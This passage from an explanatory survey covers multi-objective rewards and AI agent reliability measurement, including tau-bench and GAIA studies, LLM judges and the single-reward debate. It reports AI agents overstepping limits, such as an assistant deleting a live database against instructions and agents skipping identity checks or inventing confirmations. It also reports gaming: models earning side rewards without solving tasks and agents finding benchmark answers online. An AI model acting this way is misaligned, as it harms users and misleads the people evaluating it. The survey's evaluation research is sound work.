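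| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

The model trained with GDPO lost much less accuracy than the one trained on the plain sum, but it was still less accurate than the untrained model. The model trained on the plain sum had the highest equal-weight average even though it solved the fewest problems, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the drop in accuracy.

The image and maths results are compatible. The image models had one narrow reward, and the extra rewards covered qualities it didn't measure. In the maths experiments, correctness was a good measure of the task, and a model could earn the extra rewards without solving any problems. An extra reward is therefore safer when a model can't earn it by neglecting the main task, or when the developer makes it conditional on solving the task.

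Separate scores may also measure nearly the same thing. Yuan and colleagues found that learned scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence were highly correlated. If two of three scores always rise and fall together, equal weights count their shared content twice, as happened with the carbon charge in the microgrid study. Normalising each score does not change this. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts the normalisation for correlations, but when combined with GDPO it multiplies every advantage in a batch by the same factor, so the double counting remains.

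Changing a reward model's weight does not correct its errors, as Yuan and colleagues themselves warn. One check is to score the answers with reward models that were not used in training. When Lee and colleagues did this, MAESTRO stayed ahead, but the scores of a rival method, Rewards-in-Context, fell sharply, which suggests that it had overfit to the reward models used in its training.

Yuan and colleagues' test of open-ended answers lacks this check. Training on a plain sum raised the Qwen model's average helpfulness score from 55.1 to 78.5, but the same reward model was used for both training and evaluation. The higher score may therefore mean only that the answers better suited that reward model, not that they were more helpful.

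## Assistant and customer-service agents: twelve reliability measures

A language model with access to tools can do more damage than one that only writes answers. In 2025, for example, an assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that average accuracy does not reveal the risk of such failures. It adds twelve measures of reliability, grouped into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Together with accuracy, these form a value vector of thirteen components.

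### The tests

The study uses two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions with short answers, which a general assistant has to find by browsing the web, reading files or running code. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and succeeds if the booking database ends up in the correct state. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

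The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where they could, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load, so an agent that runs at a higher temperature may be less consistent than these results suggest.

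For further runs, GPT-4o rewrote each request in five ways, with the typos and abbreviations of real users. Other runs had renamed data fields, different date formats or tools that failed. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount or a cancellation the customer had not requested.

### How the twelve measures work

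Every measure runs from 0 to 1, with 1 the best.

| Dimension | Measures | Part of the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on repeated runs, same types of action, same order of actions, similar cost and time | All four |
| Robustness | Accuracy retained when tools fail, when data formats change and when the request is reworded | All three |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | Brier score only |
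| Safety | Share of runs without a violation, mildness of the violations | Neither |

If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat{p}_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its outcome consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

A task scores 1 if all the runs succeed or all of them fail. With five runs, a four–one split scores 0.36 and a three–two split scores 0.04. Suppose two agents are both right 60 percent of the time. One always solves the same six tasks out of ten and scores 1. The other solves every task three times out of five and scores 0.04. A company could avoid assigning the first agent the four tasks it fails, but this would not work for the second, which fails every task two times out of five.

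The lower end of the scale is harder to interpret. An agent that passed or failed each run at random, with equal probability, would average 0.2 over five runs, because on some tasks all five results would match by chance.

Robustness is an agent's success rate under changed conditions divided by its normal success rate, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80 percent of tasks normally and 72 percent when users reword their requests scores 0.90. Most models score close to 1 when tools fail, but the test is mild. The researchers introduce a fault into one call in five. According to their published code, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30 percent chance of recovery on the first retry, 50 percent on the second and 70 percent on the third. All three retries fail about 10 percent of the time, so a failure reaches the agent in only about 2 percent of its calls.

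Predictability concerns the agent's stated confidence. Calibration compares average confidence with average success among tasks with similar confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The Brier score combines the two:

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left(c_i - y_i\right)^2$$

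Here $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that is 90 percent confident scores 0.99 on a task if it succeeds and 0.19 if it fails.

The overall score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, and therefore a ninth of the overall score.

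### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

The researchers publish their scores on a dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. On 25 November 2026 it still listed the same 15 models, the newest from May. The next table gives τ-bench scores for five models, four from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google and one from its *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Model and release | Accuracy (percent) | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Runs without a violation (percent) | Overall reliability |
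|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 71.8 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 88 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, April 2025 | 59.0 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 86 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 82.1 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 94 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 94 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | 80.8 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 97 | 0.86 |

Violations fell from 14 percent of runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3 percent with Gemini 3.5 Flash. An older edition of the dashboard, from March 2026, includes earlier models. Princeton University's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the October 2024 model broke a rule in 33 percent of runs.

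The gap between accuracy and reliability is clearest on GAIA. Between the two Flash models, accuracy rose from 46.7 to 79.2 percent and reliability rose from 0.74 to 0.84. Because the two measures use different units, it is fairer to compare how far each was from perfect. The share of failed tasks fell by 61 percent, while the shortfall in reliability fell by 38 percent.

Consistency can also depend heavily on the task. GPT-5.5 has an outcome consistency of 0.83 on τ-bench. On GAIA it has only 0.60, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA. Princeton University notes that neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 is more reliable on GAIA than its predecessor.

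The τ-bench scores seem to come from three runs per task rather than the five the paper describes. GPT-5.5's 79.5 percent is 62 successes in 78 runs, three for each of 26 tasks. With five runs per task, the nearest possible scores are 79.2 and 80.0 percent. Its outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs, with all three agreeing on 21 of the 26 tasks. Using three runs makes the consistency scale coarser, and an agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each run would average 0.33 instead of 0.2.

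Scores on this measure from before the final edition can't be compared with those in it, because the original formula wrongly gave a task zero if even one run differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku's old score of 0.423 therefore means its five runs agreed on 11 of 26 tasks.

### Better calibration without better self-knowledge

Predictability depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of it. If an agent claims full confidence on every task, its calibration and Brier scores both equal its accuracy, so they rise whenever it solves more tasks.

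Gemini 3.5 Flash looks much like such an agent on τ-bench. It has an accuracy of 80.8 percent, a calibration score of 0.81 and a Brier score of 0.82, but its discrimination of 0.52 is hardly better than guessing. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the same pattern at a lower level, with 59.0 percent, 0.60 and 0.60 on the first three measures. The newer model's confidence matches its results more closely, but perhaps only because it fails less often. A customer-service manager who wanted to send doubtful cases to a person would get almost no help from either model's confidence. GPT-5.5 would be more useful, with a discrimination of 0.72 at about the same accuracy as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

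Across the dashboard's 15 models, with scores averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy correlates with predictability at 0.93 but with consistency at only 0.54. A buyer who already knows an agent's accuracy therefore learns more from its consistency or discrimination score than from its Brier score.

### Severe harm in one task out of a hundred

The safety score multiplies how often violations happen by how bad they are:

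$$R_{\text{safety}} = 1 - P(\text{violation}) \times \mathbb{E}\left[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}\right]$$

A mild violation has a severity of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a severe one 1. If a run has several violations, only the worst counts.

An agent that completes 99 percent of its tasks without breaking any rule and deletes a customer's records in the other 1 percent has a safety score of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent that commits a mild violation in 4 percent of its tasks gets the same score. At 10,000 tasks a day, the first agent would delete records 100 times a day.

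Averaging safety with the other dimensions would hide the problem further. If the first agent scores 0.80 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, its overall reliability is 0.85. Including safety as a fourth dimension would raise this to 0.885, while a perfectly safe agent with the same other scores would get 0.8875. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the average for this reason. They call violations a tail phenomenon, meaning that the danger lies in rare events, and say they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

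However, they do not set the limit that a constraint needs. Since the safety score is an average, a limit of 0.98 would allow severe harm in up to 2 percent of runs. Limiting the rate of severe violations directly would be safer.

An average can easily hide a severe violation. GPT-5.5's published safety score on τ-bench is 0.962, but it broke a rule in 6.4 percent of runs, probably five of 78, with an average severity of 0.6. Since a medium violation counts as 0.5, at least one must have been severe. Rounding can also hide violations. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.00 for both compliance and overall safety, but only 0.50 for the mildness of its violations. Presumably it had one or two violations in several hundred runs, too few to change the second decimal place.

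Like the truck's five test trips, 78 runs are too few to rule out rare harm. If the runs are independent, an agent that causes severe harm in 1 percent of runs has a 46 percent chance of causing none in 78. Aviation regulators, whose methods inspired the study, aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

### Successes that break the rules

Separate scores for accuracy and compliance also don't show how often an agent succeeds and obeys the rules in the same run. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5 percent of its τ-bench runs and obeyed the rules in 93.6 percent. The share of runs in which it did both could be anywhere from 73.1 percent, if every violation occurred in a successful run, to 79.5 percent, if every violation occurred in a failed one. A value vector for each run would give the exact figure.

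Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, measure this combination directly. They call a success corrupt if the agent reached the right result by breaking procedure, for example by skipping an authorisation step or inventing a confirmation. Their method checks four kinds of agreement:

- whether the agent's actions follow the company's policy
- whether its statements about the policy are true
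- whether it really did what it told the customer it had done
- whether the prices, dates and other data it reported match what it found

It also checks whether the agent followed the customer's instructions and answered their questions. A success does not count if the procedure was corrupt, however well the agent did otherwise.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four attempts at each. GPT-5 had the highest success rates, 79 percent on retail tasks and 60 percent on airline tasks. It solved 58 percent of the retail tasks on all four attempts. If every task had been equally hard and every attempt independent, that share would have been 39 percent, so its failures were concentrated on certain tasks.

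Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes were corrupt, depending on the model and domain. Even if only 27 percent were corrupt, a success rate of 79 percent would fall to 58 percent. The models completed between 2 and 24 percent of tasks properly on all four attempts, and their ranking changed. A company choosing by success rate alone could therefore pick the wrong model.

These rates are much higher than the violation rates in the reliability study, although both studies use τ-bench. The studies test different models and also define violations differently. Rabanser and colleagues check for a short list of breaches, such as wrong refunds and missing identity checks, while Cao and colleagues count even one false statement about the baggage policy as a violation. Some of those statements may do a customer little harm, but a rule that rejects them all treats them the same as an unauthorised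 payment. Cao and colleagues also found faults in the benchmark, including contradictory scoring and simulated customers whose behaviour led to accidental successes.

### Measures that act as vetoes

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models, Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) applies vetoes to an agent's overall record instead of to each run. It rates a system from 0 (unacceptable) to 4 (excellent) on eight dimensions: capability, robustness, safety, fairness, transparency, governance, oversight and efficiency. It has no default weights, so anyone who wants a weighted total has to declare the weights before scoring and justify them for the intended use.

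Three results override the normal ratings. If at least 20 percent of an agent's actions are unsafe, its safety rating is 0. If the agent asks for confirmation in fewer than 80 percent of the cases that require it, its oversight rating cannot exceed 1. If a benchmark's contamination score reaches 0.40, the results on that benchmark do not count. This score reflects how far the benchmark's questions may have leaked into a model's training data.

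The 20 percent threshold is very high for severe harm. The agent that deletes records in 1 percent of its tasks would fall far below it, so the ordinary scoring rules would determine its safety rating. A veto on one dimension also doesn't reject the agent. A system with a 0 for safety and a 4 for everything else still averages 3.5 with equal weights, so the deployer has to decide that a 0 rules the system out.

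The two kinds of rule can lead to different decisions about the same agent. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80 of 100 runs but breaks a rule in 12 of those successes. The rule of Cao and colleagues lowers its success rate to 68 percent. If those 12 violations are its only unsafe actions, a veto at 20 percent has no effect. The first rule suits a company that has to undo every improper transaction, while the veto suits a regulator who wants to exclude agents with a bad overall record, though the regulator would need a much lower threshold for serious harm.

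Chance matters more when a score is near a threshold. With 78 runs, an observed rate of 20 percent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Raza and colleagues attach a confidence interval to every score, so a cautious deployer could apply the veto to the upper end of the interval. Their framework is still a proposal, and they say the next step is to test it in practice.

### Language models as judges

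Both τ-bench studies use a language model to find violations, so the accuracy of their safety figures depends on that model's judgments. Rabanser and colleagues use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge agents released up to two years later. Cao and colleagues use GPT-5, which is also one of the three models they test, and a model may be more likely to overlook its own mistakes.

When violations are rare, even small error rates can distort the measured violation rate. Suppose a judge catches 90 percent of severe violations and wrongly flags 2 percent of clean runs. If an agent causes severe harm in 100 of 10,000 runs, the judge would flag 90 of those runs and 198 of the 9,900 clean ones. The measured rate would be 2.9 percent, almost three times the true rate of 1 percent, and fewer than a third of the flags would be correct. If the judge had the same error rates for every agent, the ranking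 could still be right, but a rule that vetoes agents above a fixed measured rate could reject a good one.

The safety score also depends on the judge's scale. In the reliability study, GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10. Its instructions define scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposure of personal data as an example. The researchers convert these scores to "medium", with a weight of 0.5, so an agent that exposed personal data in 2 percent of its runs would have a safety score of 0.99.

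Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that a language-model judge has reliability problems too, and plan measures that people have validated or that need no judge. A program can compare a refund with the price the customer paid without a judge, but it can't easily decide whether an agent misled someone about a policy. Cao and colleagues examined 131 cases by hand, which provides some check on their judge. A buyer could do the same with a sample of flagged and unflagged runs, including the unflagged ones to find what the judge missed.

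### What to measure

Rabanser and colleagues accept that their choice of dimensions is partly subjective. Consistency is valuable in an agent that handles refunds but not in one that suggests ideas, where users want variety. They say users can leave out or reweight any measure. They defend the four dimensions by arguing that the same concerns recur in aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people.

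Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), who write from that engineering tradition, would add recoverability and governability to the list in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. Recoverability would distinguish an agent that deletes a file with a backup from one that deletes the only copy. They also argue that a reliability figure means little without a definition of failure and a description of the conditions in which the figure holds. If a company changes the model, the prompt or a tool, the old evidence may no longer apply. By this standard, the dashboard's scores describe particular models in one set-up, and the same model could behave differently in another product.

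Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person for help. GAIA would count that as a failed task. The Brier score can reward low confidence in a wrong answer, but neither measure credits a useful request for help.

Many studies measure far less than this. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 papers on agents that do security work, such as finding software flaws or responding to attacks. It concludes that researchers have built agents that can act, but not yet agents with limited authority and behaviour that others can audit. It also points out that a successful result does not show whether an agent stayed within its permitted scope, respected the limits on its tools or used a practical amount of time and money. For example, an agent that finds a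 flaw by scanning a computer without permission may still count as a success.

### Gaming the measures

A longer list of measures does not prevent cheating. When Princeton University audited its GAIA tests, it found three ways for agents to reach the answers: a file they could open contained them, file paths included the benchmark's name, and copies were online. In many cases, agents went straight to an online copy. The researchers removed the answers and the benchmark's name from the files and blocked common websites that host the test.

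This kind of cheating would be hard to spot from the vector. An agent that looks up the answers is right every time, so it also appears consistent, well calibrated and unaffected by rewording. Testers can only detect the cheating if they examine what the agent did or keep generating new questions. Rabanser and colleagues recommend generating new questions, and warn that a developer could raise the scores without fixing the underlying faults.

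An agent can also score well on some measures without doing anything useful, so accuracy has to stay in the vector. For example, an agent that fails every task and reports zero confidence has perfect outcome consistency and a perfect Brier score, and it may never break a rule.

### Would a capable agent be reliable anyway?

If an agent solved every task, it would also be consistent, and it could be perfectly calibrated by always claiming full confidence. On the dashboard, the six most accurate models are also the six most reliable, and the correlation between the two scores is 0.92. This is some evidence that developers only need to improve accuracy, but part of the correlation comes from the Brier score, which tends to rise with accuracy.

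Rabanser and colleagues reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy, and that until agents reach it, two that are equally accurate can still fail in different ways. For example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are about a point apart in accuracy on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 is much better at recognising its own failures and Gemini 3.5 Flash breaks the rules half as often, so neither dominates the other. On GAIA, a model with 25.7 percent accuracy has the same overall reliability, 0.82, as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has 76.2 percent accuracy.

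Perfect accuracy would not guarantee safety. τ-bench checks the final state of the database, so an agent could complete every booking correctly while skipping every identity check. Cao and colleagues found violations of this general kind in more than a quarter of the successes, even in the best case.

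## The dispute over whether one number is enough

A company can measure thirteen qualities of its customer-service agents, but it still has to pick one agent. Most of the agents in the earlier cases also learned from a single number that somebody had calculated by combining the objectives. Some researchers argue that such a number is all an agent needs. In an online post, the multi-objective learning researchers Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told them after a talk in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

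### One reward for every goal

Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that people can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton go further and propose that maximising a single reward can produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels about their location. Their main example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 until the game ended. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives, but AlphaZero learned them together.

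Go has one undisputed objective, unlike a reservoir or a power plant. For problems with several objectives, Silver and colleagues write that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of them, and that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward also covers special cases such as multi-objective learning. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that the vector is the general case, because a single reward is a vector with one component. This is true of the methods, since a program that handles vectors can handle a vector of length one. But Silver and colleagues are also right if every problem with a vector reward can be converted into one with a single reward, so the dispute depends on whether that conversion always works.

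Vamplew and colleagues also think a single reward is dangerous. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets one point for each round pebble it collects, and suggest that it might learn to use tools, persuade people to help and build a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this with a thought experiment in which a superintelligent agent enslaves humanity to make paperclips. The comparison is a good argument against a reward that counts only pebbles, but an agent with the vector [pebbles, paperclips] would be no safer, because that vector also leaves out harm to people. Both kinds of reward can include harm, since a designer can subtract it from a single reward or make it part of a vector, but either one protects people only if someone measures the harm and gives it enough weight.

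### What consistent preferences require

A theorem from the 1940s gives a reason to expect the conversion to work. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions ranks those gambles by the average of a single utility. Suppose a buyer prefers plant B from the first section to plant A, and A to plant C. We can set B's utility at 1 and C's at 0, then offer the buyer a choice between A for certain and a gamble that yields B with probability $q$ and C otherwise. If the buyer is indifferent when $q$ is 0.8, A's utility is 0.8. This number reflects cost, emissions, noise and safety, although the buyer never had to compare decibels with dollars.

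The utility doesn't have to be a weighted sum and can, for example, include thresholds. The theorem averages the utilities of outcomes, so it corresponds to ESR, which applies the rule before averaging. But a learning agent receives its reward step by step, and the theorem does not guarantee that the utility can be split into a reward for each step. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, found the exact condition under which it can and added it to the theorem's original four conditions.

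| Condition | What it requires | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Having no view on which of two plants is better |
| Transitivity | If B is better than A and A is better than C, B is better than C | Preferring B to A, A to C and C to B |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change their order | A limit on the average number of violations |
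| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and the worst option is exactly as good as the middle one | Putting safety first at any price |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a fixed factor | A limit on the violations in each run |

Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ such that

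$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t$ is the first step, $h$ is everything that follows, and $t \cdot h$ is $t$ followed by $h$. The discount factor can differ from step to step, but it and the reward each depend only on the step itself.

A per-run rule like the one in the survival game fails the fifth condition. Suppose 30 points count only if a game has at most one kill. A game with no kills and a game with one kill are both worth 30. If we add a kill at the start of each, the first game is still worth 30 and the second is worth nothing. The difference between them goes from 0 to 30, but multiplying 0 by any factor still gives 0. A reward that depends only on the current step therefore can't express the rule.

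If the reward can also depend on what happened earlier, the designer can set the reward at each step to the change in utility, as Singh and colleagues did. Bowling and colleagues warn that this may require remembering the agent's whole history, which could be more than any real computer can store, though two running totals were enough in the survival game.

Similar limits appear when a designer specifies acceptable behaviour instead of outcomes. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), which otherwise reaches conclusions close to those of Bowling and colleagues, shows that if the designer already knows the one right action in every state, a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other will produce it. Specifying several acceptable policies is harder. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate a 2021 proof that every finite environment has some set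 of acceptable policies that no reward based only on the latest experience can separate from the rest.

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between two rooms, and its owner wants music in exactly one of them, no matter which. Music earns $x$ in the first room and $y$ in the second, while silence earns $x'$ and $y'$. The two acceptable policies earn $x + y'$ and $x' + y$, and the two unacceptable ones earn $x + y$ and $x' + y'$. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by letting the robot remember what it did in the last room and rewarding it for doing the opposite.

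### Goals that no single reward can express

Memory doesn't help with a limit on an average. Suppose a cautious agent scores 32 points per game with no kills, a greedy one scores 40 with one kill, and the limit is an average of 0.5 kills per game. The greedy agent breaks the limit, so the cautious one is better. But tossing a coin before each game to choose between them gives an average of 36 points and 0.5 kills, which is better still. This violates independence, because mixing the worse option into the better one improves it.

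Whatever the penalty per kill, an agent has no reason to prefer the coin toss. If the penalty is below 8 points, it does best by always being greedy, and above 8 by always being cautious. At exactly 8, both options score 32 and so does every mixture of them, including mixtures that break the limit. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example and conclude that such constraints do not always fit their definition of a goal. The definition may be too narrow, since a company with an average power budget has a clear goal. In practice, the Lagrangian method avoids the problem by adjusting the penalty during training.

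A single score for each run can't capture fairness between averages, for the same reason. The even mix of (9, 0) and (0, 9) in the section on European requirements scored 4.5 under SER, although either result alone scores only 3. If each run had a single score, the mixture would get the average of the two scores, so it could never score higher than both.

Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a strict ranking of objectives either. Such a ranking violates continuity, which requires that even a buyer who puts safety first would accept some sufficiently small risk to save money. The practical loss is smaller here. If only safety and cost count, any penalty above 6 million dollars per incident ranks plants A, B and C the same way a strict safety-first rule does. A learning agent has far more than three policies to choose from, so no penalty is certain to be high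 enough. But few buyers would pay an unlimited amount for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk.

### Plain sums in multi-task learning

A single number may be hard to learn from even when it can express the goal. Researchers have tested this on neural networks that learn several tasks at once. These networks usually learn by reducing the sum of their errors across all the tasks. Specialised optimisers instead calculate a separate direction of improvement for each task and try to reconcile the directions when they conflict.

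*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that none of the optimisers it tested consistently beat the plain sum of the task losses, as long as the network had standard protection against overfitting. The tests included a 40-task image problem and a reinforcement-learning benchmark. The sum also takes less computation, because it needs one gradient calculation per update, while most of the optimisers need one for each task.

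Gama and Grassi found in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025) that the result depends on the tasks. When a network had to identify two overlapping handwritten digits, the sum did as well as the optimisers, most of which settled on nearly equal weights. When it had to identify one digit and redraw the other, most of the optimisers did better than the sum. On street photographs, the optimiser they examined did better only after they added a third task, and its advantage grew when the network had to distinguish 19 classes instead of 7.

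They also found that well-chosen fixed weights could perform about as well as the optimisers, but searching for the weights becomes impractical as tasks are added. With seven tasks there are six independent weights, so trying ten values for each would take a million training runs. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by choosing weights from measurements such as how similar the tasks' gradients are in size.

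These results support using a weighted sum for training on many problems, but the language models that learned to guess show that it doesn't work for all of them. The results provide little evidence about what people want, because the researchers judged the networks largely by averages across tasks. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that the trade-offs weighted sums miss can include those with balanced performance across all tasks, so someone who needs a balanced result may not get one from a weighted sum.

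### Tuning by trial and error

Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to single rewards, most of which concern how engineers choose the number and what they can do with it afterwards. For a reservoir, an engineer might set a large penalty for a flood, a reward for each unit of electricity and a small penalty whenever farms go short of water. They then adjust these numbers by trial and error, as the driving researchers in the truck section did. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only a few of the possible trade-offs and may stop far from the best one.

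They illustrate this with two studies of a wet clutch, in which a piston presses plates together in oil. The controller should engage the clutch quickly and smoothly, with little loss of torque. The first study used a single reward that covered both aims implicitly and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions with different settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than those in the first study. The gain came from a wider search, and each utility function still produced one number. An engineer could do the same with a single reward by training many agents, but would have to measure time and torque separately to see what each change had achieved.

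Tuning the weights also gives engineers a decision that belongs to someone else, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. The government can't easily check their choice, because it can't tell from the weights what the results will be. Doubling the reward for electricity may not double the output. Hayes and colleagues would rather show the decision-makers the available policies, with the floods, shortages and output expected from each, and let them choose. This is also possible with a single reward, but somebody has to train agents with a range of weights and record the results for each objective separately.

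### The vase and the dog

Mannion and colleagues also object that a single value makes for poor explanations. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase, and its owner asks why it did not swerve. If the robot has learned only a single value, it can answer that swerving would have lowered that value by 3.451. This figure has no meaning by itself, because multiplying every reward by ten would change it to 34.51 without changing the robot's behavior.

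A robot with separate predictions could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5 percentage points. The owner can then check both the prediction, which may be wrong if the dog was asleep in another room, and the utility function, which may be wrong if a bump would only have annoyed the dog. If the vase was worth 50 euros, not swerving makes sense only if hitting the dog counts as at least 10,000 euros of harm, and the owner can judge whether that is reasonable.

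An engineer can train an agent on a single reward and still get the same explanation by adding a separate predictor for each objective, like the three in the truck study. The objection is therefore a strong argument for recording more than one number, but not for optimising more than one.

### When preferences change

Preferences can also change after training. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley cite climate change, animal rights and public health as areas where public attitudes have shifted quickly. When the reward changes, an agent trained on a single reward must learn again and performs badly in the meantime, whereas an agent that has learned about each objective separately can switch to another policy almost at once.

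A single-reward agent can instead train with many sets of weights, as MAESTRO does, but the designer still has to keep the reward components separate to reweight them. If people start to care about something nobody measured during training, such as noise, both kinds of agent have to learn about it from scratch.

Hayes and colleagues' remaining objection is that sums cannot express every preference. For a rule that applies to each run, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley describe a workaround in which a program outside the agent adds up the objectives and gives a single reward at the end. The agent then gets no feedback during the run, which makes learning harder. Giving the change in utility as a reward at each step provides earlier feedback, so a single reward is possible for per-run rules, though inconvenient.

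Value vectors also have drawbacks. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley acknowledge that multi-objective learning generally takes more computation, especially with many objectives, and that its software is less mature. When they wrote, multi-objective work made up less than 1 percent of reinforcement learning research.

### Training on one number and reporting several

A developer can also combine the approaches by training on one number and reporting every component. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) lists rewards that are "multi-objective or poorly specified" among nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulations. In one of its examples, an operator wants a robot to do its task well but also to work fast, save energy and avoid wear. Even if the robot learns from one total, logging the four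 measures separately would show which ones it neglects.

This takes little extra work, and it addresses much of the complaint about explanations. Papadopoulos and colleagues did it for the power grid. But the log describes only the policy that the weights led to. A government could learn from it how often farms went short of water, but not how many shortages it could have avoided by giving up a little electricity. To learn that, somebody has to train agents with other weights.

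Combining the policies of agents that have already been trained is unreliable. Abel and Ho describe a rat that wants a large piece of cheese and two small ones, one on each side. The best route to the large piece and one small piece curves toward the small piece's side. Averaging the left and right routes gives a straight path to the large piece that misses both small ones. The rat has to combine its goals before it plans, so an agent with several objectives can't learn a separate policy for each one and make the trade-off afterward.

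### Options that no weighting ranks

Every approach so far assumes that a correct trade-off exists, even if nobody has stated it yet. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that sometimes there is none. The classic example is a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home to care for his mother. He found neither option better, even though he had a good idea of what each would lead to.

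Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good either. They test for this by slightly improving one option. If the student's options were exactly equal, a somewhat more useful post in the army would make joining the army the better choice. If he still has no preference, the options were not equal. Mannion and colleagues used the same word for objectives without a common unit, which is a different property. For example, apples and oranges have no common unit, but a shopper may still firmly prefer one bag of them to another.

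A weighted sum cannot represent a hard choice, in which neither option is better and a slight improvement to one would not settle the matter. If emissions are priced at 50 dollars a tonne, plants A and B have the same total, and a one-dollar discount on either would break the tie. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore warns that a designer who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals that rule out incommensurability. The Pareto front does not identify hard choices either. If one plant costs a dollar less than another but emits ten thousand tonnes more, neither dominates the other, yet most buyers would easily choose the cleaner one.

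Wang suggests giving an agent several reward functions with slightly different weights, each representing a reasonable view, and having it prefer an option only when all of them rank that option higher. Suppose any emissions price from 30 to 80 dollars a tonne is reasonable, and plants A and B tie at 50. Some reward functions rank A higher and others rank B higher, so the agent reports a hard choice. If A becomes 500 dollars cheaper, the tie moves to about 54 dollars and the choice is still hard, as the small-improvement test requires. If A becomes 4,000 dollars cheaper, the tie moves to about 83 dollars, and every reward function ranks A higher.

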